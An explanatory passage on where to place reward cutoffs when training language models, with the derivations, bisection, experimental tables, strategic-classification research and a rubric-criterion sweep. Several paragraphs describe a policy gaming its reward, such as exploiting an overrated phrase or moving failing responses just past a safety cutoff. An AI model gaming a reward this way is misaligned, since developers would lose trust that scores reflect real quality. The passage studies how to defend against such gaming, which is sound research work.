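The optimal step reward of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, comes with a rule for placing the cutoff. Let u(y) be the utility of response y to the user and U the policy's average utility. Under a KL penalty, raising the reward of one response changes the average by

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial R(y)}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi(y)\,\big(u(y)-U\big).$$

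Raising the reward for y moves probability to y from every other response, in proportion to each response's current probability. This helps the user only if y's utility is above the policy's average. So every response above that average should get the maximum reward B, and every response below it should get 0. The best cutoff therefore equals the average utility of the policy it produces.

The proof also assumes a finite number of responses. The bound B prevents the developer from raising the best response's reward without limit, which would push the policy far from the reference policy and could lead to reward hacking.

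To find the cutoff for a prompt, Wang and colleagues sample ten responses from the reference policy and score them. They then look for the value of m at which

$$F(m)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w(y)\,(u(y)-m)\big]$$

is zero, where w is exp(B/β) for responses with a utility of at least m and 1 for the others. F falls steadily as m rises, so bisection works. The program evaluates F halfway between a value that is too low and one that is too high. If F is positive, the cutoff needs to be higher, and if F is negative, it needs to be lower. Each step halves the range.

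In the running example, the reference scores are standard normal. If they are true utilities, with B = 1 and β = 1/3, the best cutoff is 1.16, and training with it raises the average utility from 0 to 1.16. A cutoff of 0, the reference policy's average, would raise it to only 0.72, a cutoff of 1.5 to 1.09, and a cutoff of 3 to 0.08. Halving β would raise the best cutoff to 2.17, because the policy could move further from the reference policy and so meet a higher cutoff.

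In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the step with a sigmoid, because tiny score differences near a hard cutoff can reverse the reward. In their experiments, a sharper sigmoid always did better when B was small, and even the hard step remained stable. When B was large, results improved with sharpness at first but then worsened, as the step pulled the outputs too far from the reference policy.

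On one set of prompts, they also compared the optimal cutoff with simpler choices, including the cap mentioned earlier. They used two methods to steer a fixed model. ARGS scores candidate next tokens directly with the reward model, while controlled decoding uses a network trained to predict the final reward.

| Reward | Average score with ARGS | Average score with controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
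| Original | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Capped | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid centred on the reference average | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Sigmoid centred on the optimal cutoff | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The last two rows differ only in the cutoff, so they support the rule for placing it. The mean-based cutoff also made ARGS's text more repetitive. The table gives no margins of error, and the experiments don't test whether the rule helps when a policy trains on the reward for many updates.

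### When the score isn't the true utility

The proof treats the score as the user's true utility, but a gating model only estimates it. The argument can be extended to an imperfect score, though the extension derived here is unpublished. If the reward can depend only on the score, responses with a given score should get B when their average true quality exceeds the policy's average, and 0 otherwise.

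If we remove the overrated phrase and the extra reward for bad responses from the earlier example with good and bad responses, and set B/β to 3, the best cutoff is 2.18. At that score, 98.9% of responses are good, which is also the share of good responses that the trained policy produces. A cutoff at the decision boundary, 0.37, would leave 4.2% of the trained policy's responses bad instead of 1.1%. The stricter cutoff is better because responses just above the decision boundary are only slightly more likely to be good than bad, which is far below the trained policy's average.

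The overrated phrase can make this rule fail. If enough of the highest-scoring responses contain it, their average quality falls below the policy's average. The best reward for those scores is then 0, but a single cutoff can't reject responses for scoring too high.

Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of error in the score. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 hardly changed their results, but such noise has no consistent pattern for a policy to exploit. They also guided the model with one reward model and scored its outputs with another. Their method did best in all three comparisons, though only narrowly in one where the two reward models disagreed on 40% of response pairs.

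### Moving the cutoff outward against gaming

Research on strategic classification offers another reason for a stricter cutoff. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success, so parents buy books nobody will read.

In Hardt and colleagues' model, acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant. If the cost of altering data depends only on the difference between a value for the original data and a value for the altered data, the designer can predict exactly who will move to the cutoff. The designer first uses labelled examples to find the cutoff that best separates good applicants from bad ones, then publishes a cutoff that is higher by 2 in units of cost. In the running example without noise, the cutoff would rise by five units, the farthest that is worth moving for an applicant. For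 general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable unless P = NP.

A stricter cutoff protects against gaming but also burdens qualified applicants. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) start from a rule that accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, which is the most accurate rule when nobody games it. They prove that with gaming, the most accurate cutoff is at least as high, and that any gain in accuracy over the 50% rule increases the average burden on qualified applicants of passing.

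The extra effort can also fall unequally. In a sample of about 300,000 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. In a simple model where each extra point takes the same effort for everyone, raising the cutoff widened the gap between the two groups in the effort needed to qualify.

A policy may make good responses worse to get them past the cutoff. With a stricter safety cutoff, a harmless medical answer with a middling score might need extra warnings or less detail to pass, while an answer about cooking would pass unchanged. A developer could check for this uneven effect by comparing how often good responses fail on different kinds of prompt.

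The five-unit shift applies only if the policy can raise its score without improving its responses and if, like the applicants, it moves the nearest failing cases across the cutoff. If a higher safety score reflects real safety, the extra effort isn't gaming and the developer doesn't need to offset it. A KL penalty also changes the calculation, because the policy then reweights all failing responses equally instead of moving the nearest ones across.

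Applicants may take time to learn how to game a rule, so Milli and colleagues suggest raising the cutoff gradually. This might also work for training, since a low initial cutoff gives a weak policy some passes to learn from. Randomising the classifier might also help defend against gaming. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), a random mixture of two decision trees outperformed the best single tree when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard.

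### A cutoff sweep on rubric criteria

In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied a cutoff, but they applied it to the criteria in a rubric instead of to responses. They used a language model to judge 16 responses to each prompt, five times per criterion. From these verdicts they estimated the probability that real differences between responses account for at least half of the variation in a criterion's average verdicts. If the probability was below the cutoff, they dropped the criterion from the reward for all 16 responses, unless it had a very large weight or too little evidence.

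They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with three cutoffs and tested it on medical questions from HealthBench and on four other test sets.

| Cutoff | HealthBench score | Average over five test sets |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.2% | 30.6% |
| 0.40 | 46.7% | 31.0% |
| 0.55 | 49.7% | 33.7% |
| 0.70 | 44.6% | 30.1% |

On HealthBench, the lowest cutoff removed only 1.6% of criteria and made little difference. The highest removed 25.8%, and the model did worse than without a gate. Randomly removing criteria at the same rate as the 0.55 cutoff lowered the score to 43.1%. The benefit therefore came from which criteria the gate removed. Too strict a cutoff discarded useful criteria along with noisy ones.

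The sweep supports the concern that a strict cutoff weakens the learning signal, but it doesn't test false acceptance under training. A policy can't earn reward by pushing a criterion over this cutoff, because the gate keeps or drops the criterion for every response in the group. The gate also measures the consistency of a judge's verdicts, not their correctness, so a criterion can pass even a strict cutoff if the judge always rewards the same misleading phrase.
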